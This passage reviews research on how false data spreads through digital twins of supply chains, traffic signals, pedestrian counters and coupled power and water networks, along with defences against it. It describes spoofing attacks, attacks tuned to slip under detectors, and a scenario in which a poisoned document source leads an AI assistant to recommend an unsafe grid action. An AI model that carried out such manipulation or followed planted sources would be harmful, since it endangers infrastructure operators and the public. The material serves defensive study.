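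Average demand was 4 units a day, so the expected shortage was 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. A simple benchmark rule for ordering added these 6 units to the target stock. The language-model agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a chain following the rule. Most also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly.

The warnings raised the chain's average cost for all four language models tested, and the increase was statistically significant for two. Even when the port did close, the warnings produced no measurable saving. The comparison used only 10 sequences of customer demand, so it could have missed small effects. Joo and colleagues also cite an experiment on a simulated drug supply chain, in which early shortage alerts more than doubled stockpiling by language-model buyers.

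The typhoon warnings were well calibrated, so a 70 percent warning came true 70 percent of the time. If agents believed a forged warning, it could cause the same over-ordering with no benefit, and the attacker wouldn't need to tamper with sales data. Joo and colleagues did not test forged warnings.

### When a failed supplier overloads its substitutes

Order swings can do lasting damage if they push a supplier out of business or beyond its capacity. Suppose ten suppliers each make 100 units a week and can make at most 120. If one fails, the other nine can cover its work by making about 111 each. If two fail, the other eight would each need to make 125, which exceeds their capacity.

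Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Failure Modeling and Resilience Analysis of Coupled Centralized Supply Chain Networks*, simulated this process with 400 firms, split equally among suppliers, manufacturers, distributors and retailers. Each firm has an upper limit of α times its normal load and a lower limit of β times that load, below which staying open doesn't pay. When a firm exceeds its upper limit, others in the same tier take on as much of the excess as they can. The overloaded firm has a 30 percent chance of collapsing and a 30 percent chance of losing a fifth of its efficiency. Any excess the tier can't absorb can cause failures further down the chain.

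Firms also failed when they had too little work. When retail demand fell by 40 percent, the entire network collapsed once β reached 0.6, and other falls in demand followed the same pattern. The collapse is sudden largely because every firm in the model has the same β. Real firms differ in how much business they can lose and still survive, so a real network would probably fail more gradually.

The swing in the three-firm example could cross such a limit. If the third firm normally orders 50 units a period from its supplier, the rebound cuts that to 26.5 units, or 53 percent of normal. A supplier with no other customers and a β of 0.6 would fall below its lower limit. Most real suppliers could survive one bad week, but several in a row would be harder to survive.

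Extra capacity didn't always help. In one test with several simultaneous failures, the network did best when firms could handle about 1.3 to 1.5 times their normal load, and worse when they could handle more. The decline disappeared when Zeng and colleagues removed central coordination by a dominant firm. At least one of their thresholds is hard to interpret, because the network reportedly did much worse with β below 0.7 after the dominant firm failed, even though a lower β should let firms survive on less work. The network is synthetic because companies rarely publish who supplies them. The simulated attacks disable firms or their systems but don't falsify forecasts.

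### Ordering rules for bad forecasts

A firm can limit the damage from a false forecast without knowing it is false. Li and Dörfler (2024), in *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts*, assume only that the forecast error and the variation in demand stay within fixed bounds. They calculate the ordering rule that gives the smallest worst-case swing in orders. Most earlier rules of this type assume the forecast is a fixed function of past demand, but a falsified forecast may not fit that assumption.

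The guarantee covers the worst error within the bound, so it applies to deliberate errors as well as random ones. It no longer holds if an attacker exceeds the bound, and a larger bound would probably slow the firm's response to real changes in demand. The calculations cover one firm selling one product. Li and Dörfler say the method can extend to several firms, but that this is harder because the result depends on how the firms communicate.

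A simpler measure is to cap orders. If no firm in the three-firm example could order more than 10 units above normal, the false sale would raise each firm's order by 10 units in the first period. The remaining extra orders would follow later, so the cap would spread out the swing and give staff time to notice it. The cap would also delay the response to a real surge in demand.

Long and colleagues gave each language-model agent a fixed budget, which stopped it from placing huge orders after running out of stock. Additional training on simulated supply chains improved reliability more, but it requires access to the model and to results for the whole chain. Sampling several answers from the model did not remove the instability.

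Extra stock can also absorb errors. In the typhoon simulation, the importer in the benchmark chain gained a little by stocking up slightly. A reserve of 20 units would have offset the attack on Naveiro's supermarket, but the supermarket would have to pay for that reserve every weekend.

### Supply-chain twins as disruption detectors

A supply-chain twin is a live model of stock, orders and capacity across several firms. *Disruption Detection for a Cognitive Digital Supply Chain Twin* (Ashraf, Eltawil and Ali, 2023) describes one built for a simulated supplier, manufacturer and distributor. A neural network learned from periods of normal operation to reproduce 13 measurements, such as queue lengths and delivery times. When the network reproduced new data badly, a second program determined whether to raise an alarm.

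The twin took 7.1 days on average to detect a disruption, with a median of 4 days and a maximum of 23. Before the disruptions began, it wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of observations, or about seven per simulated run. A more sensitive setting shortened the delay but caused more false alarms. Other networks identified the disrupted firm and predicted the recovery time, with an average error of 13 to 20 days in the predicted time.

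These disruptions were also easy to detect, because for 30 to 60 days either one firm stopped work completely or demand doubled. A single false sale would be much less obvious, and the firms could pass on the enlarged orders within the median delay of four days. Ashraf and colleagues did not simulate an attacker, who might falsify the twin's data to hide a real disruption or invent one.

The right balance between detection delay and false alarms depends on who receives the alarm. A manager can phone the supplier before changing an order, so a false alarm does fairly little harm. If language-model agents respond to alarms as they did to typhoon warnings, each false alarm could start a round of over-ordering. In that case, a less sensitive twin might be better even if it took longer to detect real disruptions.

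No published study appears to have tested an attack on the connected digital twins of several firms and tracked how the error passes from one to the next. The experiments on false sales data measure the effect only on one firm's forecast or order, and those that track orders through four firms use genuine demand. Researchers could start by adding a false sale or a forged warning to a Beer Game simulation, which would not require a real company.

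## Cities: false data in traffic and pedestrian twins

In simulations, traffic researchers have traced the effects of a false message from the car that acted on it to a second car that reacted to the first. This is one step further than supply-chain researchers have traced the effects of a false sale. A study of pedestrian counts uses real data from city streets, but traces the error only as far as a map of estimated flows.

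### Why one parked car can change a traffic light

The US Department of Transportation sponsored the development of the Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), a traffic signal controller. Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed by radio, and a computer at the junction uses the messages to decide how long each light stays green. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) reports that I-SIG cut total delay by 26.6 percent in road tests in Arizona and California.

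Many vehicles have no such radio, so I-SIG estimates how many it can't detect. In each lane, it finds the stationary connected vehicle farthest from the stop line and assumes that a queue fills the space in front of it, at 6.56 metres per vehicle. If that vehicle is 26 metres back, I-SIG estimates a queue of four. A car parked at a nearby petrol station could report that it is stopped 262 metres back in an empty lane, and I-SIG would estimate a queue of 40. The light for that lane then stays green for a queue that doesn't exist while vehicles wait on the other roads.

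I-SIG stops estimating unseen vehicles once 95 percent of traffic is connected, but one false report can still disrupt it. The junction computer has limited computing power, so it plans only one cycle of the lights, in which each lane gets one green. It chooses the plan that leaves the fewest vehicles waiting at the end of the cycle, and uses delay only to break ties. If a false report describes a vehicle approaching slowly, the planner keeps the light green until that vehicle is due to arrive. A planner that covered several cycles could leave the vehicle for the next green.

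Chen and colleagues tested this late-arrival attack on 873 simulated traffic snapshots. It increased total delay in 99.9 percent of them, by as much as 68.1 percent. These figures are an upper bound, because the researchers tried all 1,048 possible false reports on each snapshot and kept the worst. They also conclude that the attack makes traffic 23.4 percent worse than it would be without I-SIG. That figure equals 0.734 × 1.681 − 1, so it appears to combine the improvement from the road tests with the damage from the simulation, rather than directly compare attacked traffic with traffic without I-SIG.

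A second simulation followed individual vehicles for an hour at a real junction, using traffic counts from video. Left-turn queues spilled out of their lanes and blocked through traffic. During the jam, 22 percent of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. The attacker signed the false messages with a valid certificate, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped.

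Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how I-SIG works, but Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*. Their simulated attacker trained a simple model to copy I-SIG, using 30 hours of vehicle messages and signal timings. The model was accurate enough that total delay rose by only 1.5 percent when it controlled the lights. Attacks planned with the model raised delay by 19 percent with one false vehicle at a time and by 23 percent with up to ten.

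Both studies simulate a single junction. The false reports can cause long delays, but they can't give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at once. Huang and colleagues point out that separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents this and enforces minimum and maximum green times.

Many traffic signals measure traffic with wire loops under the road instead of radio messages. *Secure Traffic Lights* (Oza, Foruhandeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a controller that shortens the green light when a loop's reading falls. The attacker replays a reading from a quieter moment, much as Stuxnet replayed old pressure values. Traffic seems to keep falling, so the controller keeps shortening the green light and the real queue grows. A standard model-based detector missed the attack, but a simple limit on how fast the reading may fall caught it.

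### Checking the reports with cameras

Junction cameras can check vehicles' reports, but they typically see only about 100 metres, while the reports travel 300 metres or more by radio. False reports usually place a vehicle beyond the cameras' range. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues extend the check beyond that range by using normal following distances to estimate where vehicles should be. Their software picks the five least plausible reports and recalculates the signal plan with each one left out in turn. If leaving out a report cuts the predicted delay by enough, the software treats that report as false.

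In simulation, this caught at least 95 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. With every vehicle connected, it caught all of them without a false alarm. It was weakest with a quarter of vehicles connected, catching 85.6 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Each 67-minute simulation contained about 70 to 140 signal plans, so a 7 percent rate means roughly 5 to 10 false alarms per simulation.

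Most of the errors occurred when a real connected car stopped in an empty lane while waiting to squeeze into the queue next to it. I-SIG then filled the empty lane with nonexistent vehicles in its queue estimate, so ignoring the car's true report improved the plan. The estimate can therefore cause unnecessary delay even without an attacker. Shen and colleagues tested only the two attacks that Chen and colleagues had devised, not an attacker who chooses positions that fit the vehicles' following distances.

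### Small signal changes that spread congestion

An attacker who controls the signals directly can spread congestion beyond one junction. Thodi, Mulumba and Jabari (2020), in *Noticeability Versus Impact in Traffic Signal Tampering*, searched for attacks that let as few vehicles as possible through a network while changing the signals as little as possible. They found that minor, well-chosen changes could cause cascading congestion. When the road between two junctions is full, drivers at the previous junction can't enter it even on a green light, so the queue spreads backwards.

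Longer attacks did more damage, while the amount of traffic had little effect on the damage from a given share of changes. But the four test networks had only 4 to 23 junctions, and the attacks lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Thodi and colleagues measured how noticeable an attack was by counting changes, and did not test whether an operator or a detector would notice them. Their equations also set only an upper limit on how many vehicles move at each step. The search may therefore exaggerate the damage by holding cars back on a clear road, which a traffic light can't do.

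### From a false message to a second car

Cars can also act on each other's messages without a traffic light between them. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, extended VaN3Twin, a simulator of road traffic and radio communication, to record each message, what the receiving car's software decides, how the car moves and the effect on surrounding traffic. The simulation uses no live road data, so Kritzinger and Karner would call it a digital model rather than a twin.

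Each run simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. A fifth of them were attackers, and 150 of the others could react to messages. Each of those 150 ran three programs: one followed the vehicle ahead, one responded to emergency-braking warnings, and one checked for possible collisions at junctions. If the programs' target speeds differed, the braking program had priority, followed by the junction program.

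The researchers wrote 76 attack profiles and grouped them into nine suites. They ran each suite separately and then all nine together. The table shows how many speed requests the cars carried out because of falsified messages, and how many collisions followed.

| Attack suite | Speed requests from false messages | Cars affected | Collisions | Collisions involving a car acting on a false message |
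|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 33 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 3,925 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 1,125 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading | 221 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 1,194 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or stale data | 229 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding with messages | 1,316 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 1,073 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on safety programs | 211 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
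| All suites together | 514 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

False speeds did the most damage. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported that it was travelling at 46 metres per second (166 kilometres an hour). The car behind sped up to follow it and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. A real car's radar or driver would probably have prevented this, but Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's safe-speed check while a car followed these commands.

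That setting may also help explain why 66 collisions happened in an hour without any attack. With so many ordinary collisions, most of the differences in the table could be chance. If collisions were independent random events, the totals from two identical runs would typically differ by about 11 or 12, so only the speed suite's increase of 39 stands out. The researchers used one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds, so there are no repeated runs to check this.

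Flooding had little visible effect on collisions, although the attackers sent about twice as many messages as in most other runs and affected the most cars. False emergency-braking warnings hardly influenced anyone, producing only five of the requests in the safety-program suite and two in the combined run. False vehicle dimensions did not change the number of collisions, but near-collisions rose from 794 to 861. Gaber and colleagues counted a near-collision when two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of hitting each other.

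Running all the suites together was no worse than running them separately, probably because the same 374 attackers were divided among 76 profiles. If they were divided evenly, only about 34 falsified their speed in the combined run, compared with all 374 in the speed run.

The combined run also produced the clearest example of an indirect effect. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so car A began to move and truthfully reported its own movement. Less than a second after the attacker's message, car B received A's report and moved off in response. A detector that checked A's message against A's actual speed would have found nothing wrong.

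B's commands came from A's messages, although B may also have received the attacker's broadcast. Gaber and colleagues describe only this one sequence and don't report how often it happened or whether such effects grow along a line of cars. The speed run may contain more cases. Of its 105 collisions, 88 involved no car acting on a false message at the time, which is 22 more than in the run without attacks. Indirect effects could explain some of these 22 extra collisions, but so could chance.

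### Why people are harder to balance than water

People on a street follow a looser rule than the mass balance of a water tank, because they can walk into a shop, board a tram or come out of a car park. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues built a pedestrian twin of Melbourne that allows for this. At each junction,

people arriving − people leaving = s,

where s is the net number who disappear into buildings and transport. It is negative if more people come out than go in. The twin learns a limit on the size of s for each junction from features such as the number of entrances and transit stops.

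Suppose 100 people an hour walk into a junction, 70 walk out and the limit on s is 40. The difference of 30 is within the limit. An attacker could raise the first count to 110 without exceeding the limit, but raising it to 150 would make the difference 80, which is 40 over. Without a limit on s, the twin could fit any false count by attributing the difference to a busy shop that doesn't exist.

The twin's 58 counters cover 1.18 percent of the 9,842 street segments, with each direction treated as a separate segment, and a neural network estimates the flow on the rest. When a count arrives, the twin corrects its estimates for that street and for others up to four segments away, then checks whether the estimated flows still balance at the junctions. A false count can pass this check if the twin can find a plausible pattern of walking that fits it.

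To test the estimates, the researchers withheld ten counters. The twin's average error at those places was 71 people an hour, compared with 93 for a simpler interpolation method. The median count across the network was 148, so the estimates are rough. They were no better than the simpler method more than four segments from a counter.

### An alarm threshold with a guarantee

For each hour, the twin calculates a score that combines the gap between predicted and reported counts with the imbalance at the junctions. It raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Engineers often choose such thresholds by hand, but conformal prediction can calculate them from past scores so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

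Suppose an operator has scores from 999 hours without an attack and will accept false alarms in 1 percent of hours. The operator uses the 990th smallest score as the threshold. If the next hour without an attack is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It can trigger an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1 percent. In general, for n past scores and an accepted rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

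The guarantee holds even if the twin predicts badly, because poor predictions produce higher scores and so a higher threshold. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many attacks the twin misses. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new scores were equally likely to come in any order. Foot traffic doesn't satisfy this assumption because it changes with the seasons. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set the threshold with data from the second half of 2022 and tested it on 2023 and 2024. The false-alarm rate was 2.4 percent (about 210 hours a year) instead of 1 percent.

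They therefore adjusted the accepted rate after every hour. An alarm makes the detector less sensitive, and an hour without one makes it more sensitive by one ninety-ninth as much. The two adjustments balance when 1 percent of hours trigger an alarm. This method brought the false-alarm rate down to 1.1 percent, but it controls only the long-run average, not the rate in any particular hour.

The adjustment also assumes that every alarm is false. During a long attack, repeated alarms would make the detector less sensitive until it mostly ignored the false counts. The original threshold has a similar weakness because it assumes nobody falsified the data used to set it. The researchers call this assumption the method's weakest link, and an operator can't fully verify it.

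### Which false counts the twin caught

The researchers added simulated attacks to the real counts from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the median time until the first alarm when the attacker controlled five counters. CATCH, from 2025, was the strongest competing detector.

| False data | CATCH, hours | Twin without junction check, hours | Full twin, hours | Full twin, missed after a week, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
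| Old counts replayed | 17 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Counts cut by 20% | 14 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Error growing over 30 days | 86 | 88 | 79 | 26 |
| Counts falsified consistently | 93 | 95 | 31 | Not given |
| Attack optimised against the detector | No alarm | No alarm | 64 | Not given |

The junction check helped most when the attacker made the five counters agree with each other. It cut the median detection delay from 95 hours to 31, though a city would still have used false counts for more than a day.

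The slower detections are less convincing, because any alarm after the attack began counted as a success. A detector that raised alarms at random in 1.1 percent of hours would first do so after a median of 63 hours and miss only 16 percent of attacks in a week. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so chance detection would probably take longer than 63 hours. The full twin did worse than the random detector on the slowly growing error, which Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues describe as "effectively invisible" within a week. The optimised attack is meant to keep the score below the threshold, so the alarm after 64 hours may also have been an ordinary false alarm.

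The junction check also limits the damage from attacks that the twin misses. With one counter under the attacker's control, the worst attack the researchers found shifted 9.4 percent of the estimated pedestrian flow without the check and 4.3 percent with it. With 20 counters, the check reduced the damage only from 62.8 to about 51 percent, because an attacker with that many counters can invent a pattern of walking that nearly balances.

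With five false counters, the check reduced the worst damage by 39 percent when it used the real street map, but by only 9 percent when it linked places by straight-line distance. All these figures depend on how the researchers searched for attacks, and a better attack could change them.

A real change in behaviour can look like an attack. When the researchers replayed the counts from the first month of the pandemic, the twin flagged 42 percent of hours. Its adjustable threshold took 19 days to settle, while a fixed threshold never did. A threshold that adjusts quickly is useful here, but it could also hide a long attack.

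The study examines only the estimated flows. Economists have used Melbourne's counts to estimate retail sales, and city planners rely on them too, but the study doesn't test how a false count would change the sales estimates or the planners' decisions.

### Plans for linking a city's twins

A city could connect its twins for traffic, energy and other services so that each can use the others' forecasts. *A Cybersecurity Digital Twin Architecture for Modelling Threats in Interconnected Systems* (Repetto and Canavese, 2026) proposes two kinds of model for the security of such connected systems. A "cybersecurity digital twin" keeps a live record of computer systems and the threats to them, for example to detect an intruder moving from one system to another. A "hybrid digital inter-twin" adds physical devices so that it can also model cascading effects.

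The aim is to help companies that depend on each other's security but currently rely on people to pass on warnings. Repetto and Canavese discuss how the models could apply to a smart city and a smart grid. Their position paper argues for building inter-twins but gives no evidence of how well one would predict a cascade.

*A Digital Twin to Improve Cyber-Social Impact* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the researchers only partly built. They emulated the computer network of a fictional industrial company and ran four attacks on it, including ransomware and malware that took remote control of machines. The ransomware encrypted 1,002 small files in 0.16 seconds, but the researchers assumed the attacker had already broken in. A language model then classified the attacks and drafted risk reports. The design calls for a human analyst to check critical cases, but the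 paper presents this only as a principle.

They rated each attack's social effects as none, low or high and added the rating to a standard severity score, without simulating how an attack would spread from the company to the city. A "high" rating can mean that the attack would reach critical infrastructure or several city services. Flooding a customer-support server, for example, got a "low" rating, which raised its score from 7.5 to 8.2 out of 10. The formula never lowers a score, so the increases reflect the researchers' ratings rather than effects observed in a city.

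Barletta and colleagues used synthetic data and plan to test the framework in real settings. To measure the spread itself, they would need to connect the company's network to a working model of at least one city service. They could then, for example, cut power to simulated traffic lights and measure the delay.

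## Between infrastructures: coupled networks and shared AI models

Infrastructures depended on one another long before they had digital twins. A power station needs a communication link to receive instructions, and the equipment on that link needs electricity. Network researchers study this dependence by removing parts of simulated networks and counting how many others fail. Their models do not simulate false data, but they help explain when a connection spreads a failure rather than containing it.

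### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a power network and a communication network of equal size. Each power station relies on one computer for control and supplies that computer with electricity, so if either fails, the other fails too. A station or computer also fails if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network.

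Suppose each network has 1,000 nodes with an average of four random links each, and a storm destroys 400 power stations. The model's equations give this sequence:

1. The 400 computers that relied on those stations fail, which leaves 600 nodes in each network.
2. Only about 527 of the 600 stations still form one connected group. The other 73 stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The communication network has now lost 473 computers, and only about 434 of the remaining 527 still form one group. The other 93 fail, along with their stations.
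4. These losses split the power network again, which leaves about 391 stations.

Because the stations need computers, failures pass back and forth between the two for about 15 stages until nothing works. Without that dependence, 527 stations would still be working.

To avoid falling apart, a network with an average of k links per node needs a share of at least 1/k of its nodes to survive the initial damage if it stands alone, and about 2.4554/k if it is half of a coupled pair. (The paper's abstract gives 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.) At an average of four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75 percent of its nodes before it falls apart, while a coupled pair collapses after losing about 38.6 percent.

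The coupled pair also fails with less warning. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that, as damage grows, the largest group in a single network shrinks gradually towards zero, whereas coupled networks collapse abruptly. In the example, losing 350 stations would leave about 460 nodes working in each network, but losing 400 would leave none.

Highly connected hubs usually protect a single network against random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs no longer provide this protection when networks are coupled, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. A follow-up, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half the system.

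### When more coupling helps

On a power grid, the failure of one line can overload another hundreds of miles away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) therefore simulates power flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of 2.42 links per node. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, two fully coupled random networks this sparse would collapse even without an initial failure. Real grids aren't random networks, so the formula is a poor guide to how much damage a particular grid can survive.

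The simulated communication network was a copy of the grid with 10 percent of its connections changed at random. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected measurements and calculated the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve overloaded lines. It could measure and control only the nodes it could reach. Korkali and colleagues made 5 percent of the grid's nodes fail at random and varied the share of nodes with a communication link. They compared three versions of this system with a model based on Buldyrev and colleagues' work.

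| Model | If a power node fails | If a communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Buldyrev and colleagues | Its communication node fails | Its power node fails | Harmful |
| Ideal smart grid | Communication continues on batteries | Does not occur | Helpful |
| Non-ideal smart grid | Its communication node may fail | The power node runs without remote control | Helpful |
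| Vulnerable smart grid | Its communication node may fail | Generation and demand there fail at once | Harmful |

In the non-ideal version, a communication node's chance of failing equalled the share of local demand that the grid had disconnected. Coupling still helped, because the control centre could relieve overloads before more lines failed. The vulnerable version added only one rule, that a power node fails when its communication node does, and this made coupling harmful. Korkali and colleagues consider that rule unrealistic, because engineers normally design grids to avoid such a dependence.

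The two groups also disagree about hubs. In Korkali and colleagues' tests, networks with hubs were consistently the most robust, probably because the communication network was nearly a copy of the grid, so hubs mostly depended on other hubs.

Without any communication network, the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the simulation with realistic power flows than in a simple model where failures spread between neighbours. The simulation assumes voltages stay normal, so it can't reproduce the low voltages that helped spread the 2003 blackout.

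A moderate amount of coupling may be best when networks share a load. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a second power network can absorb some of the first one's excess load but can also pass its own excess to the first. Adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70 percent, but adding too many raised it again. In Korkali and colleagues' models, however, the best choice was always either no coupling or full coupling.

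### What this means for connected twins

The models differ mainly in what equipment does when it loses contact. If a pump stops whenever its twin goes offline, every failure of the twin also becomes a failure of the water supply, whereas a pump that continues under a simple local controller loses only the improvement that the twin had provided. Engineers can choose between these designs before they connect anything.

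Neither group modelled a twin that sends wrong data. Every component in their simulations either works or fails, and Korkali and colleagues' control centre may lack measurements but never receives false ones. False measurements could lead the centre to disconnect customers for no reason, using the same connections that let it relieve real overloads. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation may let attackers reach more equipment, but their results cover only random failures.

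Researchers could test this in the same simulation by falsifying a few line measurements and varying the amount of coupling. More coupling would give the control centre more ways to stop a cascade and the attacker more ways to start one, so an intermediate amount might be best.

### When neighbours expose a false value

Large grids often divide state estimation among several regional estimators, each of which calculates the state of its own area and exchanges results with its neighbours. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that a false value at one estimator stays hidden only if it is consistent with every neighbour's detectors. An attacker who can fool one control room may therefore still fail if the neighbours have good measurements of their own.

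Suppose utilities A and B both estimate the pressure in a pipe that joins their networks. B raises an alarm if A's estimate differs from its own by more than 2 metres of water. If B relies on its own gauge, an attacker who controls only A's data can't move A's estimate more than 2 metres from B's without setting off the alarm.

Now suppose B has no gauge and moves its estimate halfway towards A's at each exchange. If an attacker raises A's estimate by half a metre per exchange, it is never more than 1 metre above B's. After 20 exchanges, A's estimate is 10 metres too high and B's is about 9, but no alarm has sounded. A third utility that compares the two will find that they nearly agree.

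The number of neighbours therefore matters less than the number of independent measurements. Five estimators that use the same weather service or read the same meter can all confirm the same false value. Independent measurements are most useful at the boundary between two areas, where one utility's outflow has to equal the other's inflow.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also cite work by An and colleagues (2024) on how false data spreads from one part of a divided grid to another. These studies concern estimators that cooperate within one grid. A power company's twin and a water company's twin have fewer shared quantities to compare. The power company can measure how much electricity the water company's pumps use, but it can't easily check a forecast of tomorrow's water demand.

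### One AI model in many control rooms

Utilities that exchange no data may still buy the same AI model. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) wrote *SoK*, a review of research on general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure, for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They describe a hypothetical grid operator that uses a vendor's AI assistant to investigate incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant looks up answers in engineering manuals, incident records and notes on the grid's layout.

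An attacker tampers with one of these sources or with an update to the model. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it because it looks consistent with normal procedure. The action stresses neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the same wrong information and delays the recovery.

This assistant works from documents instead of keeping a live model of the grid, so it is not a digital twin in the usual sense, but its advice enters at the same decision step as a twin's forecast. The scenario also shows a weakness of human approval, because the operator can refuse the advice but has little time and no independent information to judge it by.

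Thapa and colleagues warn that many organisations may depend on the same model, software library, document collection or update service. A single compromise could then affect all of them, a common-mode failure. They think general-purpose AI increases this existing kind of risk because a few suppliers serve many customers.

Suppose ten utilities each face a 1 percent chance per year that a corrupted update disables their forecasting model. If they use ten separately maintained models, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is about 0.4 percent. If they share one model, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but neighbours can't help each other if they all fail at once. But a large supplier may protect its updates better than ten small ones would, and it can repair every copy quickly.

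A corrupted update to a shared AI model reaches every customer, much as a false figure in shared sales data reaches every firm in a supply chain. An adversarial perturbation may spread less widely, because it misleads only the copies of the model that receive it. Two utilities in the same region might receive the same falsified weather forecast, while a third on another continent would not.

Thapa and colleagues also describe how AI meant to protect equipment could worsen a disturbance. If two protective systems react to each other's actions, their responses may reinforce each other, as in a high-gain feedback loop. In their review, they present this as a possible mechanism and don't measure it.

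### Little evidence on spread between systems

Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which 157 discuss new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 discuss how failures spread between systems. They say that evidence on how failures spread "remains comparatively sparse" because AI-related cascades between sectors are hard to observe and confirm. Their counts show what researchers have written about, not how often incidents happen.

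In *Cascading effects of cyber-attacks on interconnected critical infrastructure*, Palleti, Adepu and colleagues (2021) examined attacks on physically linked systems that include SWaT and WADI, two water testbeds in Singapore. Opening one valve sends treated water from SWaT, the treatment plant, to WADI, the distribution network, so an attack on SWaT could affect WADI without any false data passing between them. In *Cascading Failures in Interconnected Power-to-Water Networks*, Pournaras, Taormina and colleagues studied how failing power components affect a water network, and noted that little is known about how such failures spread.

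None of the attack studies on power grids, water plants, factories, supply chains and cities includes a second, separately run twin that reacts to the first and sends its own output back. Testing this would require at least two twins, each with its own plant or simulator. Researchers would falsify one reading, then measure the error in both forecasts and the physical effect on both plants over many exchanges. They would also repeat the test with the connection switched off, to separate the effect of coupling from the damage the false reading does on its own.

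The SWaT and WADI testbeds could be a useful starting point because water already flows between them. A cheaper experiment could connect two existing simulators, one for power and one for water, and measure the loop gain directly.

### Limiting how far an error can travel

Limiting what a twin may command can keep an undetected error from growing indefinitely. In the earlier example of an electricity forecast and a pump schedule, a loop gain of 1.1 made errors grow at every exchange. Suppose the water company lets the forecast change its pumping by at most 20 megawatts. The electricity forecast takes up half of any pumping error, so it takes up at most 10 megawatts. A false reading worth another 10 megawatts can therefore push the forecast off by at most 20 megawatts in total. The limit also prevents the company from responding fully to a real shortage that requires a larger change.

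Thapa and colleagues recommend a broader version of this idea, which they call "bounded deployment". It limits an AI system's permissions and connections and keeps a way to reverse its actions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries, also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

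The usefulness of human approval depends on how quickly an error grows. At a loop gain of 1.1, an error more than doubles in 40 minutes if the twins exchange data every five minutes, but in eight seconds if they exchange data every second. A person can realistically review a day-ahead schedule but not each step of a fast control loop, where an automatic limit would be more useful. CISA similarly warns that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice.

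CISA advises operators to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if an AI system fails. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's performance must be before they switch. CISA also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, so they need to practice the fallback regularly. The fallback should also use measurements separate from the AI's, as a float switch on a water tank does.

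Switching many utilities to their fallbacks at once could cause a new disturbance. Suppose ten water companies each use the same model to move 20 megawatts of pumping away from the evening peak. If the model fails and all ten return to their normal schedules, the grid suddenly has to supply another 200 megawatts. The companies could avoid this by switching one after another or by agreeing on a fallback schedule with the grid operator.

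Korkali and colleagues recommend reliable backup power for critical components, including traffic signals on important roads. The signals then keep working during a blackout, so a power failure doesn't immediately cause a traffic failure.

### Checks between twins and different models

In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, NIST researchers Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who compromises one twin could corrupt others linked to it. They suggest checking whether one twin's output is acceptable before another twin uses it. A water company could, for example, reject an electricity forecast that exceeds the grid's capacity or changes implausibly fast. This would stop crude errors, but a stealthy attacker would keep the false forecast within those limits.

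Voas and colleagues also recommend a zero-trust approach, in which each part of a system protects itself against every other part. Proving that a message came from the right twin is not enough, because a genuine twin can send a wrong forecast after receiving false data.

CISA prefers that a plant send data one way, to an AI system that has no standing access to the plant's network. An attacker who takes over the AI system then can't send commands back along the same connection, though an operator could still act on bad advice from the system.

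For especially important equipment, Voas and colleagues suggest building several twins independently and having a voting program choose the final output. With three twins, a majority vote can overrule one faulty model, but not an error that all three share, for example because they use the same learned model under different brand names. Different models aren't necessarily independent either, since attacks could transfer between detectors in the FEVA-ICS benchmark.

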